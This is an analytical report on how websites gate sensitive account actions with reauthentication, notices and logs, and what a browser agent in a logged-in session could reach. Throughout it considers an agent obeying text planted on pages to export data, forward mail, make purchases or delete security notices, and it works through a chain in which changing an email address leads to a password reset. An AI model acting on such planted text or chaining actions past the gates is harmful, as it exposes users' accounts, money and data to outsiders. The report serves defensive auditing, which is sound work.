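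There is very little evidence on whether sites require reauthentication when a user clicks the export button. Dong and colleagues included downloading account data among their six tasks at TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, but they measured clicks, screens and dark patterns. Click and screen counts don't distinguish a password prompt from a page of advice, since either adds a click and perhaps a screen. None of the studies discussed here reports how many sites ask for a password, a code or only a confirmation before an export.

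An export takes a few clicks and produces a file that is easy to send elsewhere, while reading ten years of messages page by page takes many requests, which a site can limit or notice. The file may also include material that no ordinary page displays, such as a record of past logins. An agent that obeys planted text could pass it all to an outsider in one step. A company might argue that exports don't need reauthentication because the session already shows the user most of the data. This argument has some force, especially for an agent, which can read through the pages quickly without an export.

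A service that prepares exports in the background may email the user a link when the file is ready. If the link works without a login, anybody who can read the mailbox can get the data. If the site sends the link to an address that an intruder added, the intruder no longer needs the session to get the data. Asking for a password when the user requests the export would prevent both problems, unless the intruder already has the password.

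### How an audit could test both actions

The missing test of reauthentication for deletion and export would be simple but slow. Auditors would open four accounts on each site, two with passwords and two through single sign-on, or 400 accounts for a hundred sites. They would try both actions on one account of each kind shortly after logging in, and on the other after leaving it logged in for three weeks, to catch checks that depend on the age of the login.

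Auditors should test exporting before deletion, because exporting leaves the account intact. They would record any reauthentication the site required when they requested the file and again when they downloaded it, then try the download link in a browser that wasn't logged in. On a spare account, they could change the email address before requesting the export and see which address received the link.

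The auditors would attempt the deletion in a separate session, so that a password entered for the export didn't carry over. They would have to press the final button, because Habib and colleagues stopped counting there. Then they would check whether they could cancel, whether cancelling took more than a login, and when the account disappeared. Waiting would take up most of the calendar time, because at the platforms Dong and colleagues tested, the auditors would have to come back a month later to see whether the account had gone.

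## Payment methods and the actions large services say they protect

None of the audits described so far counted how many websites require reauthentication before a logged-in user adds a card or pays with a saved one, but they offer a few observations. The Cookie Hunter reports that copied cookies were enough to add a credit card on one of the 30 sites tested by hand. Kayak's iPhone app asked for the Facebook password before it showed payment details. Auditing payments also costs money, because if a site doesn't require reauthentication, the test usually completes a purchase.

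The next best evidence is what companies publish about their own checks, mostly on help pages for customers trying to get past a prompt. These pages cover purchases and mail settings that the audits left out. But they describe the checks a company intended to build, which may differ from the ones users encounter.

### What six companies publish

In the table below, "gate" means the company describes a check that applies every time, except during any grace period after the last check. "Conditional" means the check applies only in some circumstances. "Not documented" means the action isn't on the company's lists of protected actions, though it may still be protected because companies also run checks they don't list. "Not checked" means the comparison included no page on the subject, and a dash means the action doesn't apply to the service.

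| Action | Google | GitHub | Microsoft | Apple | Amazon | PayPal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an email address or phone number | Conditional | Gate (email) | Not checked | Not documented | Not checked | Gate (One Touch) |
| Adding a payment method | Not documented | Not documented | Not checked | Conditional | Conditional | Gate (One Touch) |
| Buying with a saved payment method | Conditional | Not documented | Not checked | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
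| Changing a delivery address | Not documented | – | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not documented |
| Creating an access key | Conditional | Gate | Not checked | Not checked | – | Not checked |
| Forwarding mail | Conditional | – | Conditional | Not checked | – | – |

Help pages seldom carry a date, so most of the dates given here are those of saved copies.

Google has separate lists for personal and work accounts. For personal accounts, Google's *Verify it’s you when you complete a sensitive action* (November 2025) lists five actions for which users "must" prove their identity: viewing saved activity, changing the password, viewing saved passwords, turning on a second factor and downloading data. Google "may ask" for proof of identity when users make changes inside its products, including purchases and mail forwarding. The list for Workspace, its service for organisations, dates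 from July 2026 and includes changing the recovery email address or phone number and letting an app read the account's data. Letting an app read data is the closest action on that list to creating an access key. Workspace users see the check only when Google considers the session risky.

GitHub publishes two versions of its list of actions that require reauthentication. The shorter one, from July 2026, gives four examples, including adding an SSH key and creating a personal access token, a string that lets a program into the account. GitHub explains that each could give a new person or system access. The longer version is undated and covers eight groups of actions. It also includes inviting people into an organisation, changing webhooks (automatic messages to other services) and even viewing recovery codes. The two versions may describe different editions of the product, so the longer list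 isn't evidence that GitHub has added reauthentication requirements.

The comparison doesn't cover Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For Facebook, the best evidence is still the 2018 audit of single sign-on, which found that the site protected the primary email address with reauthentication but not the phone number.

### Adding a card

Adding a card requires its number, its expiry date and usually its security code. A thief who takes over a session at a shop can't get these details from it, so the session alone doesn't let them add the owner's card, even if the site doesn't require reauthentication. The thief could still add a card stolen from somebody else and use the account to buy things with it.

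Amazon's *Manage Payment Methods* (May 2026) tells customers to open "Your Payments", choose to add a payment method and follow the on-screen instructions. Customers can also add a card while placing an order, and Amazon saves it for future orders. The written steps don't include a password prompt, though the on-screen instructions might.

When customers add or change a payment method, the check that companies document comes from the bank. Amazon's *The card payment verification process*, a British page from March 2026, says that customers' banks may verify them when they change their payment method. Apple's *About billing and purchases in Europe and Japan* (July 2026) has a similar warning for people who add a card there.

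A bank's check confirms that the person adding a card controls it, but not that they own the account at the shop. A thief in someone else's account can add their own card and approve it on their own phone. An auditor who counted the bank's prompt as reauthentication would overstate how well the site protects the account.

If the browser has stored the user's card, an agent that can trigger autofill may be able to add the card without reading its number. An iPhone setting called Stolen Device Protection makes this harder. When it is on, using a card saved in Safari requires a face or fingerprint scan, and the phone's passcode can't be used instead (Apple, *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, July 2026). By default, the requirement applies only away from familiar places such as home and work.

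### Spending with a saved card

Once a site has a card on file, a purchase may require only a logged-in session. PayPal's One Touch feature works this way. According to PayPal's *What is One Touch and how do I use it?* (copy saved in September 2025), after a customer chooses once to stay logged in, anyone using that browser can pay at every eligible shop without seeing the login screen. Since June 2016, each purchase has renewed the arrangement, so a regular shopper may never have to log in again. The customer can't limit One Touch to particular shops.

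A PayPal One Touch session lets a customer pay, but not withdraw money or open the account settings from the payment screen. PayPal can also force a login if a payment looks risky. It says it will "always" ask for a login before a change to personal or financial information, and the "gate" entries for PayPal in the table are based on this promise. The promise is about people using One Touch, so a customer who has just logged in with a password may not have to do so again.

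With One Touch on, someone who sits down at the customer's laptop can shop without logging in, though they can't replace the email address. An unwanted purchase may be the most likely harm from an agent that has misread its instructions or obeyed planted text, and PayPal doesn't ask for a login before a purchase unless its risk checks intervene. Buyer Protection still applies to One Touch purchases, which helps if the goods never arrive, but PayPal doesn't describe it as a remedy for a purchase the customer regrets.

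Some customers don't seem to know they have such an arrangement. In *Paypal doesn't ask for password while checking out in a on-line store*, a post on PayPal's forum, a customer reports that the password prompt had disappeared a couple of months earlier, even at shops they were using for the first time, and that they wanted it back. One Touch would explain this, but a single post isn't enough to confirm it.

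Apple lets customers choose when a purchase requires a password. On a Mac, the App Store and Apple's other media shops can require one for every purchase, for none, or only when 15 minutes have passed since the last purchase, according to Apple's instructions from November 2025. The Apple TV app offers the same three choices, according to an Apple page from June 2026. Read literally, the Mac instructions let one password cover several purchases under the 15-minute setting, as long as each comes within 15 minutes of the last. Turning on the fingerprint reader for purchases removes that allowance. These settings apply in Apple's own apps, where a browser agent doesn't normally work, but they show why an auditor has to record the user's account settings. Depending on those settings, the same service could count as gated, ungated or conditional.

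Apple may also require customers to verify their payment details before they start buying from a new device, according to its July 2026 explanation of how it uses payment information. Someone using a stolen password on another computer would then need the card as well. An agent on the owner's usual computer would probably never see this prompt.

The only purchase check on Amazon's British page is again the bank's, and it applies to "some purchases". The bank may ask for a fingerprint or face scan, or send a code to the customer's phone or email. An agent with access to the mailbox could enter an emailed code but couldn't supply a fingerprint. Amazon Pay, which lets people pay at other shops with cards saved at Amazon, sometimes also asks customers to sign in to Amazon to complete the bank's check.

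Google says it may check a customer's identity before a purchase, such as a Pixel phone from its own shop. Customers who fail the check can sometimes continue as guests. A guest would normally have to enter card details, so the check still protects the saved card even if the purchase goes ahead.

### Sending the goods somewhere new

OWASP recommends asking for credentials before a purchase goes to a new address, because a thief who buys a laptop with somebody else's saved card still has to receive it. A shop could also ask for the full card number again for these orders. Using a saved card would then require the same knowledge as adding it, but only when theft is most likely, and customers who order to their own homes would notice no change.

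None of the pages compared here documents a reauthentication rule for delivery addresses. The comparison did not include Amazon's pages on delivery addresses, so it doesn't show whether Amazon publishes one. PayPal promises to ask for a login before changes to "personal" information, which may include addresses, but it doesn't name them.

The clearest published rule about addresses comes from a smaller company, the auction site Catawiki. According to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* (December 2024), sellers need a code sent by email or phone whenever they change their payment details, email address or phone number. The rule for shipping addresses applies to people who haven't signed in for more than a year. This sensibly protects abandoned accounts but leaves regular buyers without a documented check.

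Address checks also don't stop a thief from buying goods that are delivered electronically, such as gift cards and game codes.

### Forwarding mail

Forwarding a user's mail can expose their accounts at other sites. If an agent follows planted instructions and forwards the mail to an outsider, the outsider receives copies of the password reset links and login codes that those sites send. The user's address at each site stays the same, so the sites have no change to check.

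In August 2023, Google extended its identity check to three Gmail actions: adding a forwarding address, turning on IMAP (which lets another mail program download the messages), and creating or editing filters (*Stronger protection for additional sensitive actions taken in Gmail*, 2023). A filter can forward selected messages or delete security warnings before the user reads them. For all three actions, Google asks for proof of identity only if it judges the session risky.

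Microsoft's *Turn on or off automatic forwarding in Outlook.com* (September 2026) says that users with two-step verification will have to verify their identity again. Users without it will be prompted to turn it on, which an intruder may be able to do with their own phone. Microsoft also directs some users to inbox rules, which can redirect mail to another address. An auditor would have to test those rules separately, because reauthentication on the forwarding page offers little protection if an inbox rule can redirect mail without it.

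### A two-hour window and a risk score

In May 2013, GitHub began asking users for their password before "dangerous actions" such as adding an email address. It asked again only every few hours so that people wouldn't have to type it constantly (GitHub, 2013).

GitHub publishes how long a user can go without a sensitive action before it asks for reauthentication, currently two hours, so an outsider can test whether it protects the actions it lists. An auditor logs in, performs no sensitive action for more than two hours, and then tries one from the list. If the action goes through without a prompt, either the documentation or the reauthentication check is wrong. With a two-hour wait before each attempt, one person could test about a dozen actions in a day on a single account, leaving deletion until last. An auditor in another country should get the same results.

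An auditor can also run the test in reverse, by reauthenticating and then checking whether a second action goes through without a prompt. In *How to exit "sudo" mode?*, a thread on GitHub's forum, a user called sos4nt asked how to end this prompt-free period early, and the reply was that there was no way to do so by hand. If that is still true, someone who types the password and then hands the browser to an agent can't easily bring the prompts back, except by logging out or waiting.

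GitHub also documents an exception for accounts that employers manage through their own identity provider, which have no GitHub password or second factor to ask for. GitHub explained in *Sudo mode now applies to the administrator account* (2023) that it had turned off reauthentication for all such accounts and was now turning it on for the administrator who sets them up. Ordinary staff still aren't asked to reauthenticate, but GitHub is testing a way to send them back to their employer's identity provider to do so, starting with Microsoft's. An auditor who tested only a staff member's managed account would therefore miss the prompts that personal accounts get for every action on the list.

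Google's check is harder to describe because Google doesn't publish the signals or the score that triggers a prompt. The July 2026 page advises people whose action Google has blocked to try again from a device they normally use or from their usual location, which suggests that the check considers both. Google (2022) introduced the check for Workspace accounts in August 2022, giving the example of a hijacker who tries to change the name on an account. That October, Google (2022) added signals of possible cookie theft to the checks on its administrators' console.

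An auditor who sees Google's prompt knows that the check exists, but the absence of a prompt shows very little, because the action may be unprotected or the session may have looked safe to Google. Even after 30 independent attempts without a prompt, the 95% upper limit on how often the check appears is about 10%, and that limit applies only to the same kind of device, place and account. Repeated attempts probably aren't independent, because each one makes the device more familiar to Google.

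Google's check is also hard to audit with new test accounts, because passing it requires a phone, security key or signed-in device that has belonged to the account for at least seven days. A tester who triggers the check the day after opening an account may be unable to pass it. The audit would then record a block where an established user would see a prompt or nothing.

Google may block the action for seven days if the user can't prove their identity, but after that the action is available "even without the verification". This helps account owners who have lost their phones, but it also lets an intruder who keeps the session for a week complete the action, unless the owner intervenes first. The owner has some chance of doing so, because Google sends a critical security alert to trusted devices after a failed or unfinished check in Gmail.

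Apple's Stolen Device Protection is also conditional, but Apple publishes the main condition, which is whether the iPhone is in a familiar place. Users can apply the extra checks everywhere, so an auditor could test every protected action without leaving a familiar place. Some changes, including setting a new account password, require two face or fingerprint scans an hour apart. While the protection is on, users can't make these changes on Apple's account website. This stops an agent in a desktop browser more reliably than a password prompt, which a password manager could fill in.

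### When the documentation and the prompts disagree

Published lists leave out some checks. Berkeley Lab's *Google recently implemented an identity verification requirement for actions it deems sensitive* tells the American laboratory's staff that they may have to verify their identity before adding a Gmail delegate, another person who can use the mailbox. Google's page for personal accounts doesn't mention delegates, perhaps because the check exists only for organisations or because the page lists only examples. Someone relying on that page would have marked the check as not documented.

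In *Amazon Store Card Won't Work on All Shipping Addresses*, a customer of Woot, a shop that accepts Amazon logins, found that a saved card worked for only some of the addresses in their Amazon address book. The person who replied for Woot couldn't explain why. The restriction could be a deliberate defence against sending goods to unfamiliar addresses, or a fault.

Companies may have a good reason not to publish everything that triggers reauthentication, because thieves could use a full list to avoid the checks. "Not documented" is therefore weak evidence that an action is unprotected, and it is weakest for the companies that invest most in risk-based checks.

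The opposite error is to count a documented check that users seldom encounter. PayPal can confirm a customer's identity in several ways, including a texted code, a phone call and entry of the full number of a saved card. But PayPal's *Why do I have to complete a security check?* (July 2026) lists new or unusual activity, such as a login from a new device, as the trigger for these checks. PayPal's *What is multi-factor authentication and a remembered device?* (July 2024) explains that a remembered browser counts as one of the two factors for logging in, paying and taking "other actions", so the customer usually needs only the password. *What is Multi-Factor Authentication?* (January 2026), from PayPal's small-business service Zettle, says that a remembered device also makes it easier to change bank account details.

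A company can truthfully advertise two-factor checks on sensitive changes even when an agent running in the customer's browser automatically supplies one of the factors.

The date of a test or announcement also matters. Google began rolling out its Gmail checks on 23 August 2023, paused the rollout on 8 September to evaluate how well the checks worked, and resumed by 28 September. Anyone who tested Gmail during the pause might have found no check on an account that was due to have one, even though a reader of only the original announcement would have assumed it was there.

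Apple currently says customers "might" have to verify payment details on a new device. In *Payment Verification* (2020), a customer on a PC quoted a message saying "you must verify your payment information before you can make purchases". This report confirms that the check existed in December 2020 and could stop a purchase. It doesn't show how many new devices trigger the check, because people who buy something without trouble don't post about it.

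A browser agent might also trigger checks that its user never sees. Google's *Verify it’s you when you complete a sensitive action in Ad Manager* (May 2026) gives an unusual reason for the occasional prompts in the company's advertising products, which is that they help Google confirm that no computer program or bot created the account or is using it for abuse. None of these companies explains whether an agent's way of clicking and typing could trigger a prompt even on a familiar device. An auditor could test this by having a person and an agent attempt the same actions in the same browser, several weeks apart, and comparing the prompts.

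## Notices and activity logs where there is no gate

A site that lets a logged-in user change the account's email address without a password can still alert the owner by sending a message or keeping a log the owner can check. Neither interrupts the user, so a company worried about annoying its customers may prefer them to another password prompt. But the owner learns of the change only after it has happened, and many of these notices and logs cover only logins.

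### A hundred popular services

*Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure* (Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) is the largest survey of these notices and logs. It covers the 100 highest-ranked services in Tranco that had an English site and let the researchers open an account without a payment card or similar details. The tests ran from May 2024 to July 2025.

Three researchers divided up the services and spent up to 30 minutes searching each one for anything that might help an owner detect an intruder. Then they logged in as the intruder on one computer, using a VPN to change their apparent location, a browser altered to misreport itself and a clock set three hours slow. On another computer, they logged in as the owner and looked at what the service showed them.

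The audit found 200 notices and logs on 71 of the 100 services and none on the other 29, which include Booking.com, Spotify and TikTok. Of the 71, six had logs that gave no details of the logins, and four showed only when the logins happened. Altogether, 39 services gave the owner too little information to tell that a second device had used the account.

The other 61 described the device or the location, but on 41 of them the researchers could disguise where the intruder's login came from. A site identifies a visitor's browser and operating system mainly from a line of text that the browser sends, which an intruder can edit. Only Apple's two sites showed serial numbers, which a browser can't fake.

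Some logs also missed logins. An intruder who logs out disappears from Adobe's list of active sessions. Microsoft's "Recent Activity" page recorded visits to the account settings but not logins to any of the eight Microsoft services in the study.

The figure of 29 services with nothing is probably too high, because some services send a notice only when a login looks unusual for the account, and a new account has no usual pattern. Sahin, Sahin and Li (2025), in *Was This You?*, opened accounts on 50 popular sites and used them every two days for two weeks, then logged in from a different device that appeared to be in Lithuania. They received notices from 34 of the 50 sites (68%), while Bhattacharya and colleagues received them from 37 of 100. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, also collected login notices from Spotify and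 Tumblr, neither of which sent one to Bhattacharya and colleagues.

A more serious limitation is that the testers only logged in, scrolled and clicked. They never changed a password or an email address, so the 29 could include services that notify the owner of every such change. Most sites in the CISPA audit notified the owner after a password change. Booking.com, one of the 29, notified the owner of one change to the login settings in the 2018 audit of single sign-on.

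### Which logs record changes

Bhattacharya and colleagues sorted what they found into two types of notice and five types of log.

| Type | What it shows | Services (of 100) | Can it record a change to the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security notification | A login or a security change, usually by email | 30 | Yes, but most described logins |
| Verification notification | A login code or link, with details of the attempt | 9 | No |
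| Device log | Devices that have used the account | 35 | No |
| Session log | Current and sometimes past sessions | 26 | No |
| Security log | Logins and changes to passwords, recovery details or second factors | 31 | Yes |
| Activity log | Purchases, searches and other ordinary use | 35 | Not to security settings |
| Audit log | Security events and ordinary actions, often by several users | 9 | Yes |

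The numbers come from the paper's list of individual services, which includes 35 with activity logs. The paper's text reports 28, apparently because it counts the eight Microsoft sites as one.

Security logs and audit logs are the two types of log meant to record changes to an account's security settings. Thirty-one services had a security log and nine had an audit log. DigiCert had both, so 39 services had at least one. (These are not the same 39 that gave too little information about logins.) Eight of the 39 with logs are the Microsoft sites, which share their logs, and five are Google sites, which also share theirs. If each of those groups counts as one service, 28 of 89 services (31%) had at least one of the two types of log.

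Even that share is probably too high, because a security log may record only logins. Weebly calls its log "Login History". Mozilla's can record that the password has changed, but gives little detail. Google's covers more of the relevant actions. *Account Security Interfaces* (Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's log includes changes to the password and recovery details, as well as requests to download the account's data. The entry for a download request could be the only sign in the account that its data was exported. Google keeps the log for 28 days.

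The study's public dataset, *Data and Screenshot Extension for Publication* (2025), includes screenshots of the logs on each service. They don't show which logs would record a new email address, because the testers never changed one. To find out, someone would have to change the address on each service and check its log again.

Of the remaining 32 services that had any notices or logs, 13 had an activity log, where an owner might spot an unwanted purchase but not a new recovery address. The other 19, including PayPal and Dropbox, had only notices, device logs or session logs. The list shows no activity log for amazon.com, although customers can see past orders there, so the researchers probably missed some activity logs.

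Owners also have to find the logs. Reaching one took 3.3 clicks on average, and Twitter kept its logs under "Apps and sessions" rather than "Security". Audit logs are often long and full of technical identifiers because companies write them for developers and administrators. The researchers received no notices from 34 of the 71 services, so an owner would learn of an intruder there only by checking for one.

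### Whether owners act on a notice

To test how people respond to a login notice, Markert and colleagues recruited Americans for what they described as a study of mental rotation, the ability to picture an object from another angle, and had them open accounts on the study's website. A week later, they emailed 119 of the participants about a login from California, using Chrome on Windows, that had not taken place. They based the email on the most common features of 72 real notices, including instructions for anyone who didn't recognise the login.

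Within two days, 26 of the 119 participants (22%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 30%) had changed their password. Another 110 participants received a similar email after actually logging in, and none changed their password, which was the right response.

Of the 93 who ignored the false login, 14 thought the email itself looked suspicious and eight didn't understand it. Eleven said they had logged in themselves, though they hadn't. Seven said the account wasn't worth protecting, which was reasonable for an account that existed only for a study. Leaving those seven out raises the share who acted to only 23%, but others may have felt the same without saying so. People would probably take more care over a bank account or their main mailbox.

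People describe themselves as more careful than this. In Sahin and colleagues' study, all 12 interviewees who had received notices of malicious logins said they had changed their passwords. For *Who is Trying to Access My Account?*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 258 Americans about notices of attempted logins and password resets. Of the respondents, 65% said they would log in to look for suspicious activity and do nothing more if they found none, and 46% suspected that such a notice might be phishing.

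Some account owners need help to act on a notice. *I'm 73, you can't expect me to have multiple passwords* (2025), a study of older adults in Ireland, showed participants a warning that their password was compromised. Three said they would ignore it because they took it for a scam, and one knew how to change a password only through "forgot password".

Account owners who do act on a notice may act too late. Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Huh and colleagues of 249 LinkedIn users, in which about 46% of those told to reset their passwords did so, after an average delay of 26.3 days. LinkedIn was not warning them about a change in progress, so they had less reason to hurry. But an owner who took that long to respond to a deletion notice would use up most of a 30-day grace period. One of Sahin and colleagues' interviewees received a notice at once and managed to limit the damage, but the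 intruder had changed so much that the interviewee had to contact customer support to get back in.

All this evidence concerns logins, passwords and attempted access. Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to a notice that their email address or second factor has changed. They might respond better, because it is easier to know whether you changed your email address than whether you logged in to a website on a particular day. Fatigue should also be less of a problem. Only 9% of Markert and colleagues' participants wanted a notice of every login, but most people change their email address so rarely that a notice each time would add little to their mail.

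### What a browser agent leaves in the logs

None of these studies tested a browser agent, so its effect on the logs has to be inferred from how the logs work. An agent in the user's browser normally acts within a session that is already open, so it doesn't need to log in. The site therefore has no login to report and no new session to list, and the device log still shows the user's own laptop.

If the agent does have to log in, for example through Facebook, the new entry shows the user's own device and location, the details people rely on most. Of Sahin and colleagues' 20 interviewees, 16 judged a login by its location and 11 by its device. Seven looked at the time, which might expose an agent working at 4 a.m. but not one working while the user is at the computer.

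Better device logs wouldn't solve this. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that services show permanent identifiers such as serial numbers wherever they can, which would help an owner spot an intruder's computer. But when an agent uses the owner's computer, a more accurate log would only make its actions look more like the owner's. Most of Wei and colleagues' participants said they would respond to a worry by logging in and looking around. Someone who did that could check the list of devices, find nothing wrong and stop there. An agent that runs on its developer's servers, however, would probably appear as an unfamiliar device in an unfamiliar place.

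A log of changes is still useful because it shows a new recovery address no matter who added it. The owner only has to decide whether they wanted the change. This is harder if an agent regularly manages their accounts, since the log probably won't distinguish the agent's changes from the owner's. Even then, a change the owner never requested is a reason to investigate.

An agent that has misread its instructions has no reason to hide the change. But an attacker could plant text on a page to make the agent delete the email notice from the user's open mailbox. Users can also edit some activity logs from inside the account. Facebook lets them delete entries from an activity log, and Dailymotion lets them clear an entire log. Sites could send a notice to the user's phone as well, which would be harder for the agent to remove, and could make the entries in their security logs permanent.

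The advice in current notices also suits the theft of a password better than an agent's mistake. About two-thirds of the 72 real notices that Markert and colleagues analysed recommended changing the password. A new password does little to help once an agent has put an outsider's email address on the account. The owner needs a way to restore the old address, and the notice is useful only if it reaches that address.

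Companies may be slow to make such changes. Bhattacharya and colleagues sent services 58 reports of problems they had found and received 25 replies that went beyond an acknowledgement. Most of these replies rejected the report on the grounds that an intruder would already need access to the account. Reddit gave this reason, although it requires a further check, such as the password, before it logs out every session. A browser agent has access from the start, so a company that reasons this way would probably reject a report about agents too.

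## How uneven the coverage is and what a browser agent can do as a result

A browser agent can complete any account action that a site doesn't protect with reauthentication, so it matters how often sites protect each one. Researchers have measured this for five actions, in five studies that tested largely different services over about fifteen years.

| Action | Study | Year | Services | Share gated | Main error |
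|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the password | Krause and colleagues | 2024–25 | 96 | 83% to 95% | Leaves out 291 of the top 402 sites |
| Changing the password | Bonneau and Preibusch | 2010 | 147 | 76% | Old, and mixes popular sites with random ones |
| Changing the email address | Ghasemisharif and colleagues | 2018 | 22 | 32% | Accounts opened through Facebook, often without a password |
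| Changing second-factor settings | Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues | 2021 | 85 | 55% or 56% | Misses gates that appear only when a login is old |
| Removing a second factor | Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues | 2021 | 80 | About half | Misses gates that appear only when a login is old |
| Deleting the account | Liu, Jia and colleagues | 2022 | 52 | 42% | Phone apps, and any kind of check counts |
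| Exporting data, adding a card, paying with a saved card | None | – | – | Unknown | – |

The year is when the tests were done, or when the study was published if the researchers don't give a test year. The first figure is a range because the published counts don't show how many sites had neither a current-password field nor an earlier identity check.

Services protected password forms with reauthentication much more often than the other actions counted. Between a third and a little over half of the services protected each of those. Developers may be protecting the password and neglecting the rest, but the real gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Two of the errors, testing soon after login and using accounts without passwords, lower the other figures without changing the password figure.

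The last row is the most worrying if a browser agent is using the account, because the agent could easily buy something by mistake or export data at an outsider's request.

### How far sites agree with each other

The entropy formula from the second-factor study (0 bits for full agreement, 1 bit for an even split) can be applied to the counts from the other studies. The table also gives the chance that two services picked at random from a study differ, which is easier to picture.

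| Action | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two services differ |
|---|---|---|
| Current-password field, 2024–25 | 0.65 | 28% |
| Email change, 2018 | 0.90 | 45% |
| Account deletion in apps, 2022 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Second-factor settings, 2021 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Removing a second factor, 2021 | About 1 | About 50% |

A user who knows whether one site requires reauthentication for password changes can guess fairly well whether the next site does. For account deletion and second-factor settings, the guess is barely better than chance.

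The entropies for passwords and email are less clearly different than they look. The email sample has only 22 sites, so the 95% interval for the share gated corresponds to an entropy anywhere from 0.63 to 1.00 bits. The password interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.81 bits, so the two overlap. The password figure also leaves out the identity checks that 11 sites made before opening the form, and counting those as gates could lower it to 0.30 bits. The difference between the shares gated, 83% for passwords and 32% for email, is far too large to be chance, but it may be due as much to the type of account as to the action.

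Nor does entropy show that most sites in the password study had the gate and most sites in the email study didn't.

The samples also limit the comparison. Every site in the second-factor study supported a second factor, and every site in the email study accepted Facebook logins. The email tests and the latest password tests were seven years apart. A difference between two rows could therefore come from the action, the choice of sites or the passage of time, and the data are not enough to separate these causes.

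### Several actions on the same sites

Testing several actions on the same set of sites would remove most of these problems. No audit has covered every action on the list, but a few have covered two or more.

The second-factor study found similar rates of reauthentication for changing the settings and for turning a factor off, although turning it off is more dangerous. Krause and colleagues compared two ways to set a new password, the change form and the reset process, and found inconsistencies within individual sites. About 15% of sites notified the owner after one kind of update but not the other, and about 13% used a CAPTCHA on only one. They found no two sites in their sample with the same update pattern.

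The 2018 audit of single sign-on is the most revealing because Ghasemisharif and colleagues tried to change both the password and the email address. For a selection of services, they listed which of the two they could change without authentication. At the clothing shop ASOS, they could change both. At Pinterest and the dating app Zoosk, they listed only the email address, but at Zoosk they still reset the password by first replacing the account's email address with their own.

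An audit that checked only password forms might have flagged just six of the 15 websites that allowed an email change without reauthentication. On the other nine, someone could change the email address and then reset the password.

A reauthentication check protects an account only to the extent that the site's other actions don't offer a way around it. The percentage of sites that protect each action doesn't show this, so the protection has to be calculated for each account.

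### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority in an account is everything it can complete without the user providing a fresh credential, including actions that its earlier actions make possible. Computing it starts with three lists.

- The credentials the agent can present at the start, called C₀. The session is always one. Others might be a mailbox open in another tab, or a password that an unlocked password manager will fill in. The agent doesn't have to know a password to present it.
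- What each action requires. An action may have alternatives, such as "the password" or "a code from the phone", and the agent needs to satisfy only one of them.
- What each action yields. Most actions yield no credential. Resetting a password yields the password, and changing the registered email address yields control of the registered mailbox.

The calculation then goes in rounds:

Aₖ₊₁ = every action that the credentials in Cₖ permit

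Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ together with every credential that the actions in Aₖ₊₁ yield

The calculation stops at the first round that adds no credential, and the last set of actions is the effective authority. Every earlier round adds at least one of the account's few credentials, so if the agent lacks *n* credentials at the start, the calculation takes at most *n* + 1 rounds.

The definition assumes that the agent never loses a credential. In practice, some sites end the session after a password change, and deleting the account ends all access. An agent might therefore have to act in a particular order, and at some sites it might have to log in again partway through. A careful calculation would exclude any action that the agent can't reach regardless of the order of its steps.

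Wang and colleagues applied much the same reasoning to logins and password resets, but not to sessions that are already open. They wrote each site's requirements as logical rules and simplified them with Karnaugh maps, grids that circuit designers use to shorten logical expressions. For example, if a site asks for a password and a texted code at login but also resets the password by text message, the two rules simplify to one in which the text message alone is enough, so the site has only one factor even though it appears to have two.

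They also showed that a credential can look necessary when it isn't. If the site resets passwords by email, anyone with access to the mailbox and the phone can get into the account without knowing the original password.

Of the 49 sites that allowed a login with a single factor, 8 accepted an emailed code or link at the login page. When the researchers also included password resets, access to the user's email was enough to log in at 44. The count for text messages rose from 8 sites to 31. The count for passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key held on the user's device, stayed at 15 because none of the sites used a passkey to reset a password.

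The same calculation can cover several accounts, since one account can sometimes be used to log in to another. Ghasemisharif and colleagues found that 52% of the identity providers they examined also accepted logins from other identity providers. In their example, an attacker uses a hijacked BitBucket account to open the user's GitLab account. Among the 100,000 most popular sites, a Facebook account could directly open accounts at 7,287, and going through a second provider added 226. That is only 3.1% more, and it depends on users having linked their accounts in this way, so most of the damage comes from the accounts that Facebook opens directly.

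### A shop with six actions

A hypothetical shop requires the password only to export data or delete an account. An agent starts with only the session. The last two columns show the round in which each action becomes possible, first for this shop and then for the same shop if it also required the password to change the email address.

| Action | Requires | Yields | Email change ungated | Email change gated |
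|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order with the saved card | Session | – | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Change the delivery address | Session | – | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Change the email address | Session, plus the password if gated | Registered mailbox | Round 1 | Never |
| Reset the password | Registered mailbox | Password | Round 2 | Never |
| Export the data | Session and password | – | Round 3 | Never |
| Delete the account | Session and password | – | Round 3 | Never |

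By this calculation, the agent can reach all six actions, including export and deletion, which would appear blocked in a simple count of gates. Removing the gate from deletion would not change that total, because the agent gets the password anyway. Adding a gate to the email change would reduce the total to two.

If the agent is following text planted by an outsider, the outsider will own the new mailbox and carry out the reset. The account's owner therefore has to worry about what the agent and the outsider can do together.

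If the user's mailbox is open in another tab, the agent can reset the password in the first round and do everything else in the second, whether or not the shop gates the email change. The agent is limited to two of the six actions only if the shop gates the email change and the user also keeps the mailbox out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, it can complete all six.

If the shop required a code from an app on the user's phone before deleting an account, the agent couldn't delete it in any of the four cases, unless the shop let someone turn off the second factor with only the session and password.

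### An estimate for twenty accounts

Suppose someone is logged in to 20 accounts and lets an agent use the browser. From the password study, we can roughly estimate in how many of those accounts the agent could set a new password using only the logged-in session.

Between 5 and 16 of the 96 forms had no check, and 20 × 5/96 is 1.04 while 20 × 16/96 is 3.3. The answer is therefore about 1 to 3 accounts. It assumes that:

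- the 20 sites are like a random draw from the 96, which excludes most banks
- each account has a password and no optional second factor
- the agent has no access to the mailbox or to saved passwords
- the sites still work as they did in early 2025, and treat an old session like a recent one

The number of accounts of this kind would vary widely from user to user. If the true rate is 5 in 96, about a third of such users would have none. If it is 16 in 96, only about 3% would have none, and one user in ten would have six or more.

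The estimate would be too high if checks are stricter at banks or on old sessions, and too low for less popular sites, where open password forms seem to be more common.

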